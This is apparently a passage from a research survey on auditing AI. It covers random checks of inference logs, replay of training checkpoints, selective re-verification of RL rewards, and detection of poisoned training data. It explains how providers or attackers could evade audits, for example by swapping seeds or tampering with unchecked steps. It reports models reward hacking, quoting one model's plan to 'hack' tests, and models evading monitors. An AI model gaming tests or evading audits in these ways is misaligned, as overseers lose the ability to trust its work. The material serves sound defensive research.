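| TOPLOC, as used for INTELLECT-2 | Random batches, after the provider has submitted fingerprints | Only if the provider stored fingerprints |
| VeriLLM | A public random draw, after the provider has sealed its activations | Only with sealed activations |
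| IMMACULATE | The auditor's own requests, sent like a customer's | Only if the company kept the sealed logits |
| Velasco and colleagues' billing test | Random prompts, or saved bills | Yes, with access to the model's probabilities |
| Chen and colleagues' length test | Pairs of test questions | No |

Most of these methods select outputs at random, and the provider learns which ones only after it can no longer change them. Karvonen and colleagues give an example of how a dishonest provider could exploit a predictable choice. At temperature zero there is no random noise, so anyone with a copy of an open model can check an output without the seed. But if auditors check only temperature-zero requests, a provider can run the full model for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest. Wang and colleagues go further than random selection by making checking jobs indistinguishable from ordinary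 ones to the computers that run them.

Random selection can give some outputs a higher chance of being checked than others. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which checks blocks of a model's calculation, suggests choosing the sample to suit the threat. If the concern is that a provider swapped the whole model, checking one block at each step is enough.

For the developer's log, the important outputs may be the answers to dangerous requests. Suppose there are 50,000 of these among the million, and the developer uses 8,000 of the 10,000 re-runs on them. A single altered answer among them then has a 16% chance of being checked, compared with 1% under uniform sampling. Each of the other 950,000 outputs has only a 0.2% chance, so this plan is worse than uniform sampling if the attacker altered one of those instead. The developer should also classify outputs by their prompts, because an attacker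 who replaces a dangerous answer with a polite refusal removes the evidence in the answer that it needed checking.

### When a false output passes the check

A dishonest provider that uses a cheaper model to save money changes many outputs slightly. A random sample will almost certainly include some of them, but each one is only weak evidence. An outsider who edits the log to hide an incident may replace a single output with completely different text. Re-running that output once would probably expose the change, but only if the auditor picks it.

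The re-run exposes the change only if the outsider left the prompt, the seed and the model version unchanged. An attacker with access to the model can replace the prompt with a harmless one, generate a new answer and store both. The re-run will then match the stored answer, because the model did generate it from the stored prompt.

An attacker can sometimes replace a dangerous answer with one that passes a re-run just by changing the seed. Suppose the model gave a dangerous answer to a request that it refuses one time in ten. The attacker can try new seeds until the model refuses, which takes ten attempts on average, and store the refusal with its seed. The attacker can also change the recorded model version to a safer one and store a new answer from that version. Storing activations doesn't prevent either attack if the attacker can replace them too.

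An incomplete record can also make an honest output look false. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. The outputs from two companies diverged from those of the reference copy, probably in large part because the companies' software added an older set of standard instructions to each prompt. A log therefore has to include everything the model received, not only what the user typed.

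The developer can prevent later substitutions by sealing each output together with its full prompt, seed, settings and model version, and giving the fingerprints to someone else. A dishonest provider could still try several seeds before it answers. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers let customers set the seed for each request, which would also prevent this if the customer keeps a record of the seed.

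## Replaying steps of a recorded training run

A developer can re-run one logged output without looking at the others. A training step is harder to check because it starts from the weights that all the earlier steps produced. To check one, an auditor needs records from which to restart the training partway through.

At each step, the training software computes the loss, which measures how wrong the model is on a batch of examples. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The learning rate controls the size of this update. A provider that trains a model for a client might skip updates, use the wrong learning rate or plant a backdoor.

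### What an auditor needs for a replay

Saving everything after every step takes a lot of storage, so providers usually save only occasional checkpoints. Xia and colleagues stress that, besides the model's weights, a checkpoint must hold the optimizer state (running averages of past gradients), the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the position in the training data. Two runs with the same weights but different running averages would take different next steps.

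To check step 8 of a run with a checkpoint every five steps, the auditor does the following:

1. Get the checkpoint from step 5 and compare its fingerprint with the sealed one.
2. Load the complete state and the recorded batches for steps 6, 7 and 8.
3. Run those three steps in order.
4. Compare the resulting weights, losses and update sizes with the records.

The checked stretches of training also have to belong to the delivered model. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, point out that someone could submit records from one run and a model from another. To rule this out, the auditor checks that each stretch starts from the weights the previous one ended with, and that the last stretch ends with the delivered model. The auditor only has to compare fingerprints, so this can be done for the whole run.

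### Exact matches and tolerances

Rounding makes replayed steps differ from the recorded ones even when the provider is honest, as it does for model outputs. An auditor can either allow small differences or require the provider to train in a way that makes exact replay possible.

A tolerance wide enough to pass honest runs can also pass false ones. Nguyen and colleagues set theirs by replaying parts of the auditor's own training run. For one image model, the tolerance was so wide that a stretch of 50 steps passed even though the trainer had computed only 35 of them.

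In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) compare gradients instead of weights. They ran honest training on ten types of GPU, measured how much the gradients differed, and multiplied those differences by three to get the tolerance. No attack succeeded in their tests, including attacks designed to stay within the tolerance while changing particular answers. When they set the tolerance on one dataset and applied it to another, it wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest stretches of training.

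False rejections weaken deterrence, because an honest provider may be punished too. Su and colleagues include this in the condition for deterring a provider that cheats to save money. If cheating brings no other benefit, honest work pays better when

(p − f)(R + L) > c.

Here p is the chance of catching a cheat, f is the chance of rejecting an honest provider, R is the payment for the job, L is the penalty and c is the amount that cheating saves. With a payment of 100, a saving of 20, p = 10% and f = 0.5%, the penalty has to exceed about 111.

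Xia and colleagues chose exact replay. On matching hardware and software, they reproduced all 2,100 steps they tested, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, without any differences. Exact replay requires the provider to train with slower versions of the basic GPU operations, which always add numbers in the same order. Together with record-keeping, this lengthened training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 13.4% with short training texts and by 49.9% with texts four times as long. The fingerprints and checkpoints accounted for less than 1% of training time. The provider has to use the slower operations at every step, even if the auditor checks only a few.

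### From the largest updates to random draws

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early version of this audit, partly to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the batches and settings. For each pass through the training data, the auditor replays the steps that produced the Q largest changes between consecutive saved weights. Jia and colleagues chose the largest changes because honest training tends to change the weights gradually, and because a forger's errors should be easiest to detect in large changes. The rule also limits the auditor's work. If a pass has 1,000 steps and the trainer saves the weights every 50, checking the two largest changes means replaying 100 steps.

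Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that these checks were not robust, partly because of the rule for choosing which updates to verify. An attacker who knows any fixed priority rule can tamper with the steps ranked too low for the auditor to check.

A random draw gives every part of the run some chance of a check. Nguyen and colleagues draw k stretches of training at random. If the trainer made up a share f of the run, the chance of catching this is at least

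1 − (1 − f)ᵏ,

provided that any made-up stretch fails its replay. With a tenth of the run made up, ten draws should catch at least 65% of such runs, and 29 draws at least 95%. In experiments on small models, ten draws caught between 51% and 69%. The lower figures came mostly from unlucky draws.

The same experiments show why the auditor can't rely on the trainer's own statistics. Nguyen and colleagues tested three detectors that looked for anomalies in reported losses and gradients. The detectors rated a partly made-up run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

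Random draws are still unlikely to catch a small change. In these runs, an attacker who altered a single stretch, for example to plant a backdoor, had only a 1.5% to 12% chance of being caught. The auditor should wait to reveal the draws until the trainer has sealed the whole run. If the auditor has promised a fixed number of draws and reveals them one pass at a time, the trainer can see when the budget has run out and knows that nobody will check the rest.

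### Checking unusual steps more often

ReplayAudit, a system Xia and colleagues published in November 2026, randomly picks which training steps to re-check, guided by how suspicious each step looks. After the provider seals the records, the auditor scores each step on two reported figures, the change in loss since the previous step and the size of the update. The auditor measures how far each figure is from its median for the run, relative to the typical distance, and adds the two results to get the score.

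The 15% of steps with the highest scores form the unusual stratum. The auditor draws about 80% of the steps to check at random from this stratum, and the rest at random from all steps not yet chosen. A high score makes a step more likely to be checked, but only the replay determines whether the auditor rejects it.

Let N be the number of steps in the run, k the number of altered ones, h the number of steps in the unusual stratum and k_H the number of altered steps among them. The auditor makes s_H checks in the stratum and s_R checks elsewhere. The chance of picking at least one altered step is

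1 − [C(h − k_H, s_H) / C(h, s_H)] × [C(N − s_H − k, s_R) / C(N − s_H, s_R)].

The first fraction is the chance that the checks in the unusual stratum miss every altered step there. The second is the chance that the remaining checks also miss, given that the first ones did. If the stratum has fewer than s_H honest steps, its checks must include an altered step, so the chance of detection is 100%.

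Xia and colleagues applied the formula to six training runs of 200 steps on a 7-billion-parameter model. Each run had five altered steps, which used a learning rate four times too high in three of the runs and skipped the update in the other three. The unusual stratum had 30 steps, so an audit of ten steps checked eight there and two elsewhere.

| Altered steps in the unusual stratum | Runs | Chance that ten checks pick an altered step | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
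|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | All three with altered learning rates | 64% | 19 |
| 1 of 5 | One with skipped updates | 30% | 33 |
| 0 of 5 | Two with skipped updates | 5% | 92 |
| Uniform sampling, for comparison | Any | 23% | 74 |

Altogether, the unusual stratum held 9 of the 15 altered learning rates but only 1 of the 15 skipped updates. A random 15% of the steps would have held about two of each. The difference may be partly because the score measures distance from the median. Quadrupling a typical update moves its size three times as far from the median as reducing it to zero does.

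### Audit times, and what the auditor had to know

To see whether fewer checks saved time, Xia and colleagues timed audits of a 100-step run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They used attacked runs to determine how many checks each method needed for at least a 90% chance of picking an altered step. They then did that many checks on an honest run, so no audit could finish early by finding something wrong.

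| Attack used to set the budget | Altered steps in the unusual stratum | Checks, uniform / guided | Median time in seconds, uniform / guided | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five altered learning rates | 2 of 5 | 37 / 12 | 265 / 135 | −49% |
| Ten altered learning rates | 5 of 10 | 20 / 6 | 189 / 63 | −67% |
| Five skipped updates | 0 of 5 | 37 / 46 | 265 / 365 | +38% |

These percentages are rough because most of the medians come from only three audits, and other jobs were using the same machine at the same time. In a separate test with two checks, the audits took 45, 245 and 250 seconds.

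More importantly, the budgets depend on k and k_H, which a real auditor doesn't know. Suppose the auditor expects altered learning rates and makes 12 guided checks, but the provider skipped five updates instead. If none of the skipped updates is in the unusual stratum, the guided checks have an 11% chance of including one, compared with 48% for 12 uniform checks. An auditor who wants a guarantee has to plan for the case where the stratum contains no altered steps, and uniform sampling needs fewer checks in that case.

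The provider also writes the figures that determine the scores. Xia and colleagues recalculated the scores after replacing the altered steps' figures with ordinary-looking ones. The unusual stratum then contained none of the altered steps, and a 90% chance of detection again took 92 checks instead of 74. A replay would expose the false figures, but only for the chosen step and any steps it replays to reach it.

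In the 200-step runs with ten checks, a step in the unusual stratum has about a 27% chance of being picked, and any other step about 1%. Uniform sampling gives every step a 5% chance. A provider that can make any alteration look ordinary is therefore better off under guided sampling. With four checks or fewer, rounding assigns all of them to the unusual stratum, and the auditor replays any other step only if it is on the way to a chosen one.

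Guided sampling makes sense when an alteration is hard to disguise, or when the auditor is mainly worried about careless providers rather than deceptive ones. Honest mistakes, such as an error in the learning-rate schedule, won't come with false reports to hide them. An auditor who is unsure can spend more of the budget on the uniform draw, which limits the loss if the scores are useless.

### Why the number of checks is not the cost

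The guided audit for five altered learning rates made about a third as many checks as the uniform one but took about half as long. Some checks take longer than others because the auditor has to replay every step between the checkpoint and the chosen step.

With a checkpoint every five steps, checking step 7 means replaying two steps, and checking step 10 means replaying five. Step 6 requires the most replaying, at six steps, even though it comes right after a checkpoint. Its score depends on the change in loss since step 5, so the auditor must also confirm the loss at step 5 by replaying steps 1 to 5.

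Checks can also overlap. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues' auditor checked steps 1, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11, 34 and 35 before finding a false report and stopping. Because it handled each check separately, it replayed some steps more than once, for a total of 34 replays of only 16 distinct steps. Checking all 100 steps of a run this way takes 395 replayed steps, almost four times as many as replaying the run once from start to finish. Xia and colleagues note that sharing replays between checks could avoid some of this work.

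If checks share replays, the computation each check adds depends on which other steps the auditor checks. Once the auditor has replayed steps 6 to 10 to check step 10, checking steps 6 to 9 takes almost no more computation. In the recount game, each recount uses one unit of the budget regardless of what else the defender recounts. Overlapping checks made the air marshals' problem NP-hard, but here the auditor only has to decide how many steps to replay after each checkpoint. If the auditor has estimated the value of checking each step, dynamic programming quickly finds the best way to divide a fixed number of replayed steps among the checkpoints.

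Replaying from checkpoints also makes coverage uneven. Suppose an auditor picks ten of 200 steps uniformly and checks them as Xia and colleagues do. An altered step right after a checkpoint has about a 27% chance of being replayed, because the auditor passes through it on the way to later steps, while one right before the next checkpoint has only about a 10% chance. A provider who knows the method would therefore tamper with steps right before a checkpoint.

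Nguyen et al. and Su et al. avoid this weakness by drawing whole stretches between checkpoints. The ten separate checks replay about 40 steps on average. The same amount of work would cover eight of the 40 stretches in full, which gives every step a 20% chance of being checked.

The spacing of the checkpoints also affects how long a check takes. Replaying one step of the 7-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 seconds, while loading a checkpoint took about a tenth of a second, so closer checkpoints make checks faster but take more storage. Su and colleagues found that saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage by a factor of 1,996, but the auditor has to replay up to 2,000 steps to check one.

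### A training run that anyone can replay

Exact replay usually requires the auditor to have the same type of GPU as the provider. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement for an entire training run in *OPEN-1B*. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model on 400 billion tokens in a way that lets anyone reproduce any of the 80,957 steps exactly on an ordinary computer, including an Apple laptop.

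To do this, Donaghy and colleagues fixed the details that normally vary between machines. Every sum adds its terms in the same order on every type of chip. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, and the order of the training data doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. An auditor with one machine processes one by one the batches that the 48 original GPUs handled in parallel, then combines the gradients in the original order. They published the training data, the code, a fingerprint for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps.

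Exact replay leaves no tolerance for an attacker to exploit. An auditor can also detect a step that used undisclosed data, even if it changed the weights only slightly. Donaghy and colleagues consider this important because a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. Replay can't detect harmful examples in the published data, because training on them is part of the declared procedure.

Training cost about five times as much as it would have with ordinary optimised software. Calculating the fingerprints alone took about 6 of the 28 seconds in a typical step. Partly because of this cost, Donaghy and colleagues trained their model on a tenth as much data as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. Their model averaged 25.4 across a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

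A single auditor still can't check the whole run. A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 powerful GPUs, so one such GPU would need roughly 20 minutes to replay it, and more than a day to replay the 100 steps between two checkpoints. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many independent auditors each certify some of the steps.

This would work best if someone assigned the steps. If 80,957 volunteers each chose one step at random, about 37% of the steps would remain unchecked. If each volunteer instead took a different stretch between checkpoints, 810 could cover the entire run. Exact replay would also make strangers' reports easier to trust, because anyone who doubts a report can repeat the same steps and should get the same fingerprints.

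## Choosing which training rewards to double-check

A provider might falsify a training run to save money, for example. A language model can also fill a developer's records with false entries simply because training rewards it for doing so. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, an automatic test gives each answer a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Each reward is a record, and it is false if the model finds a trick that passes the test without solving the task. Training then makes the trick more common. Researchers call this reward hacking.

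*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies two examples. In a set of LeetCode programming tasks, the model can define its own version of the function that runs the tests, and the grader then executes that version. In Countdown-Code, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can write a different target into its solution file. Given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 50, it could add the numbers and change the target to 15. Commercial models take such shortcuts too. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) quotes the reasoning of an OpenAI model in training. The reasoning included the words "Let's hack" and a plan to return success immediately for an empty input, because the tests only checked what the program returned.

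The developer can re-verify a pass with a stronger test, such as a larger set of hidden tests, but may not have the budget to run it on every answer. The developer also can't tell from the cheap test's records which passes are false. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training record would look the same whether all the passes were correct or some were false, because the test rewards both equally. In their small experiment, a model learned to pass a faulty test 99.4% of the time while giving correct answers only 2.2% of the time. When they re-checked a random quarter of the passes and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct. But when Li and colleagues adapted this correction to Countdown-Code, false passes rose to 65%.

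Developers can also repair the quick test. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that this removed the score inflation but barely improved the model's capabilities.

### Why some false passes matter more

Li and colleagues used a common training method called GRPO (group-relative policy optimization). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The difference, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

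A pass therefore counts for more when few other answers to the same prompt passed. If k of the K answers in a group pass and the rest all receive the same lower reward, each pass has an advantage of

√((K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk)).

| Passes in a group of 16 | Advantage of each pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0 |

In a group of 16 answers, training reinforces a false pass almost seven times as strongly when it is the only pass as when it is one of twelve passes. If all 16 answers pass, none scores above the average, and the group has no effect on training.

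### What a caught false pass should receive

Let a be the reward for a pass and b the reward for an ordinary failure (3.5 and 0.5 in the LeetCode experiments). The obvious correction for a false pass is to restore the true record by changing its reward from a to b, as *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) does for confirmed hacks. Li and colleagues instead give a caught false pass 2b − a, which is as far below b as a is above it (−2.5 for LeetCode).

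The table shows the difference for a group with four false passes and twelve failures. Its rewards are relative to the group's average, before division by the standard deviation.

| Reward for each false pass | Group average | False passes, relative to average | Failures, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (not caught) | 1.25 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 (ordinary failure) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (reversed reward) | −0.25 | −2.25 | +0.75 |

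With the ordinary failure reward, this group stops encouraging the trick, but unchecked groups still encourage it. The reversed reward makes this group discourage the trick. The discouragement is exactly as strong as the encouragement would have been only when every pass in the group is false and all the other answers have the reward b.

The same arithmetic suggests why random checks can fail. If the developer checks such a group with probability q, the average push towards the trick is 1 − 2q times its original strength, so training discourages the trick only when q exceeds one half. A larger penalty can make up for infrequent checks when an auditor wants to deter a person, but not in these groups, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the penalty.

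### Fewest passes first

Li and colleagues concentrate the checks where false passes have the largest advantages. At each training step, the developer does the following:

1. Set the budget as a fixed share of all the passes in the batch.
2. Sort the groups by their number of passes, fewest first, and break ties at random.
3. Check every pass in each group, in that order, for as long as whole groups fit in the budget.
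4. Check the next group with a probability equal to the remaining budget divided by its number of passes, and then stop.

Suppose five groups have 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 passes, and the budget covers nine of the 27. The developer spends seven checks on the first three groups and then checks the group of eight with probability 2/8, which makes nine checks on average.

Li and colleagues compare selection rules by adding up the advantages that false passes still have after the corrections. A lower total should mean that the training step discourages hacking more. The value of a check in a group with k passes, d_k, is the average drop in the total from checking the whole group, divided by k. If every pass in the example is false and each group has 16 answers, the rule lowers the total about 3.5 times as much as using the nine checks on the group with 12 passes.

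Getting the most value from a limited number of checks is again a knapsack problem, but this is the fractional version, which allows taking part of an item and can be solved by sorting items by value per check. The fraction here is the probability of checking a group. Checking a group with a probability of one quarter uses, on average, a quarter of the checks and brings a quarter of the benefit of checking it for certain. The benefits from different groups also add up, unlike the corrections in the NP-hard recount game, because training calculates advantages separately for each group.

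Sorting by value gives the same order as sorting by number of passes only if d_k never rises as k increases. This is the main condition of Li and colleagues' theorem, and it can fail if false passes are rare in groups with few passes. For example, if the pass is false in a tenth of the one-pass groups and every pass is false in the twelve-pass groups, a check is worth about 1.5 times as much in a twelve-pass group as in a one-pass group.

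The opposite pattern seems more likely, because few answers pass when a problem is hard. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that when leading coding models tried to look up the answer instead of working it out, they did so mostly on the hardest problems. In the first five steps of Li and colleagues' LeetCode runs, 55% to 63% of the rule's checks found a false pass, compared with 44% to 46% of checks on random groups.

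The theorem also covers only rules that check whole groups, choose them by their number of passes alone, and give every caught false pass the same reward. The mix of true and false passes in a group may depend on how many passes it has, but not on the random draw that selects groups. The theorem applies to a single training step with the model held fixed, so a rule that is best at every step may not produce the best model.

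### Results on two sets of tasks

Li and colleagues started from models that had already learned to cheat, with false passes making up about a quarter of their answers. On LeetCode, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 40 more steps, using the reversed reward and a budget to check a third of the passes. They ran each method three times, except training without checks, which they ran once.

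| Passes the developer checked | False passes in the last ten steps, as a share of all answers | Checks per run |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0% to 0.2% | 1,314 to 1,385 |
| Random groups | 36% to 52% | 2,451 to 2,714 |
| Random single passes | 46% to 56% | About 2,650 on average |
| None | 53% | 0 |

The rule needed about half as many checks as random selection because the budget is a share of the passes, and there are fewer passes once the false ones disappear. The rule didn't clearly change how many problems the model solved.

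This result depended on the reversed reward. In single runs that checked eight groups per step, choosing the groups with the fewest passes but giving false passes the ordinary failure reward left 46% of answers as false passes, compared with 42% for random groups. With the reversed reward, the same selection left 0.04%. Under the failure reward, hacking spread to prompts where most answers passed. The share of false passes in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to more than 80%, and these are the groups which this selection rule puts last. When the failure reward was the only correction, even re-checking every pass left between 1% and 21% of answers as false passes.

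In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues compared the rule with a full audit that also used the reversed reward. With a budget of 28% of the passes, the rule used 28% as many checks as the full audit. On 1,000 new problems, its accuracy was 2.1 points lower than the full audit's in one run, the same in another and 2.2 points higher in the third. Better selection could reduce the number of checks further. A rule given a list of the false passes in advance did about as well with 648 checks instead of 1,403, mainly by skipping groups where a check would change nothing.

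### When the rule fell short

A budget of 10% of the passes was too small for LeetCode. Two runs ended with false passes in 40% and 45% of answers, whereas two runs with a 20% budget ended below 0.3%. With the 10% budget, lowering the reward for a caught false pass to −11.5 suppressed hacking for about 15 steps, but it then returned. A 20% budget also failed when Li and colleagues began the audits at step 120 of the original training instead of step 80, leaving 31% of answers as false passes.

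In that later test, Li and colleagues also tried a more flexible rule, which could check part of a group and used earlier results to estimate where checks were worth most. It lowered the total advantage of false passes further than the simple rule did, but 48% of answers were still false passes. Whether the total was positive or negative at the start correctly predicted whether hacking would persist or nearly disappear in 33 of 39 runs, but the size of the total didn't show which of two rules would work better. Chance may be part of the reason, because when only part of a group is checked, which of several similar false passes gets the penalty depends on luck, but they could not identify the cause.

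### Estimating what a full audit would do

Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman recommend nearly the opposite priority in *Audit the group, not the patch* (2026), a blog post about coding agents. According to Li and colleagues, Sakib and colleagues favour groups with more passes because they want to accurately estimate the training signal that a full audit would give. Li and colleagues want to discourage hacking as strongly as the budget allows, and they accept that their update will differ systematically from a full audit's.

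An estimate can be right on average if the developer divides each correction by the probability of checking that group. Suppose a full audit would change a false pass's advantage from +1 to −1, and the developer checks its group with a probability of 28%. If the developer checks the group, the correction of −2 becomes −2/0.28, or about −7.1, and the advantage becomes about −6.1. Otherwise the advantage stays at +1. The average is −1, but the advantage used in any one step is far from −1. Checking groups with many passes more often makes the estimate more accurate, possibly because those groups have more rewards that could be wrong.

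Sakib and colleagues measured this kind of error on stored attempts, without training a model. Li and colleagues trained models using the scaled correction, with every group equally likely to be checked. In Countdown-Code, false passes fell to about 2% or less, but accuracy on new problems was 8 to 11.5 points lower than with the fewest-passes rule. A full audit did about as well as that rule, so the loss came from the estimate's randomness, not from the quantity it estimates.

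In one further run, Li and colleagues chose the probabilities of a check to reduce this randomness, and the gap shrank to 1.2 points. Groups with fewer passes had higher probabilities of being checked, so the two aims don't always require opposite priorities. But choosing the probabilities took another 5,250 checks, which Li and colleagues did not count in the training budget.

### Could the model adapt to the rule?

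Unlike the attacker in a security game, a model in training doesn't study the audit plan and choose a best response. Training could still favour tricks that succeed on nearly every attempt, because the developer checks groups with many passes last. Hacking did spread to such groups under the failure reward. With the reversed reward, it collapsed within about ten steps, before it could spread. Li and colleagues didn't test larger models or longer training, so hacking could return later.

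Even a full audit with this correction can't remove a trick that succeeds every time. When all 16 answers in a group are false passes and the developer gives each one −2.5, their rewards are still equal, so every advantage is zero. Audits therefore have to start while some answers still fail or solve the task honestly.

A developer could also reserve some checks for randomly chosen passes, much as Xia and colleagues do when they replay training steps. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) explains that a developer who never uses the strong test on some kinds of answers can't detect errors in them. Random checks would at least reveal a trick that had spread to the groups with many passes.

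### What the strong test must get right

Li and colleagues assume that the strong test is reliable, and in both of their environments it was practical to run on every answer. They didn't study a strong test that was resource-intensive or made mistakes. If the strong test has a blind spot, training may push the model towards answers that exploit it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors. The strong test also has to make different mistakes from the weaker test, because an accurate second check can add little if its remaining errors duplicate those of the first (*VStress*, 2026).

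Rejecting correct answers is also harmful, especially on hard problems. A correct answer that is the only pass among 16 has an advantage of 3.75. If the strong test rejects it by mistake, the reversed reward changes this to −3.75 and training discourages a rare success, whereas the ordinary failure reward would only have removed the encouragement. Because the rule checks groups like this first, such mistakes would do the most damage on problems where the model has the most to learn.

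The developer also has to decide what counts as a false pass. A LeetCode answer can solve the problem and still replace the test function. The strong test accepts such an answer because the solution is correct, so training continues to reward the trick. In the runs that checked random groups, between 84% and 95% of the final answers defined their own tests, and at least a third of all answers did so while also being correct. The fewest-passes rule with the reversed reward reduced the share of answers that defined their own tests to less than 0.4%, although it never penalised a correct answer for containing the trick.

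## Finding poisoned examples in training data

The false rewards in the previous experiments came from the model's own attempts during training, but false records can also enter the data before training starts. Developers take much of their data from public web pages and hired annotators, and an attacker who writes some of those pages or labels can change what the model learns. Researchers call this data poisoning. Attackers often try to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger, so the model seems normal.

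### How few examples are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger dataset dilutes the poison. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on up to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, aiming to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They ran each set-up three times, training 72 models in total.

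The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn, which would offset the dilution. Souly and colleagues also used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

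Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one may take more poisoned examples to teach. The experiments didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

Attacks on preference data, which records which of two answers a person prefers (as votes on Arena do), seem to need a larger share of the records. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that shifted a model's outputs with false labels in 1% to 5% of the data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites another experiment, in which planting a universal backdoor required at least about 5%. If 1% of the labels are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Recognising a false label is harder, because honest annotators also disagree with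 each other. If they disagree about a fifth of the pairs, relabelling 300 of them produces about 60 honest disagreements and only about three false labels.

Web documents require far larger samples. If the documents in the 260-billion-token dataset average 1,680 tokens, like the poisoned ones, there are about 155 million of them. By the formula for random samples, an auditor has to read about 1.85 million to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned documents. In the 12-billion-token dataset sized for the smallest model, the auditor has to read about 85,000 for the same chance. The required sample grows with the dataset, even though the attacker doesn't need to add more poisoned documents.

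Disabling the backdoor takes much more reading than detecting it. The auditor has to remove 150 of the 250 poisoned documents to get down to 100, the number that failed to create a backdoor. To find 150 on average, a random audit would have to cover about 60% of the dataset, or 93 million documents.

These figures assume that a reader recognises a poisoned document on sight. A program could scan the whole dataset for gibberish, so sampling is mainly useful for poison that only careful review reveals.

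### Data audits as a security game

Kim and colleagues propose choosing which data to review with a security game, like those used to schedule airport patrols. The attacker, who may be a dishonest annotator, chooses which examples or labels to corrupt to push the model as far as possible from the developer's stated principles. The developer has a limited budget and commits to an audit policy in advance. The payoffs would reflect how much misalignment each corruption causes if the developer misses it.

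The developer could discard or relabel suspicious examples, compare different annotators' answers to the same question, or inspect the examples that affect the model most. Weaker language models could do some of this work at lower cost, but they may miss subtle corruption.

Random checks matter because annotators can partly learn which examples and people the developer tends to re-check. Kim and colleagues assume this partial knowledge as a precaution, since a policy that works after a partial leak should also work against attackers who know less. They don't expect attackers to know the whole policy.

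They outline similar games for two later stages. Before releasing a model, a developer would divide its reviewers among fields such as coding and medicine, based on how often the model fails in each field and how much harm a failure does. After release, the developer would decide which of several models should handle each task. The "attacker" in these games can simply stand for the worst case.

The proposal is a research agenda, with no experiments or worked-out audit plan. Kim and colleagues name several obstacles. To set the payoffs, developers would have to use noisy data that changes over time to estimate how much misalignment each example causes. Annotators may also collude. Since security games assume a very strong attacker, Kim and colleagues also want to know what a developer could guarantee against a weaker one.

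The standard audit game also fits poisoning badly because it assigns each target a payoff that doesn't depend on what else is attacked. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents achieved nothing and 250 were enough, so the value of one document depends on how many others there are. Annotators are more natural targets, since one dishonest annotator may supply thousands of labels and the developer can dismiss anyone it catches. Someone who publishes a web page anonymously faces no such penalty, so auditing web data may remove poison but can do little to deter it.

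### Ranking examples by influence

Influence estimates are the most direct way to find the examples that affect a model most. They predict how much a behaviour would change if one example counted slightly more in training. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, start from the standard formula

influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ.

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the example, so −∇ℓ is the direction in which training on that example moves the model's weights. The matrix H describes how sharply the loss on the whole dataset curves in each direction, and its inverse reduces movements that would make the model fit the other examples much worse. The gradient ∇φ is the direction that increases the behaviour, so an example gets a high score if training on it moves the weights that way. Computing H exactly takes too much computation for a language model, so researchers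 approximate it. A faster method ignores H and measures only how closely −∇ℓ lines up with ∇φ.

To test these scores, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model then also gave harmful answers to questions on other subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They removed a fifth of the examples, retrained the model 12 times with different random settings, and had another model judge its answers to 44 questions.

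| Examples removed before retraining | Share of answers that were misaligned |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | Almost unchanged |
| The 20% with the most influence | About 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | Almost 55% |
| The 20% that a safety classifier rated most harmful | Almost unchanged |
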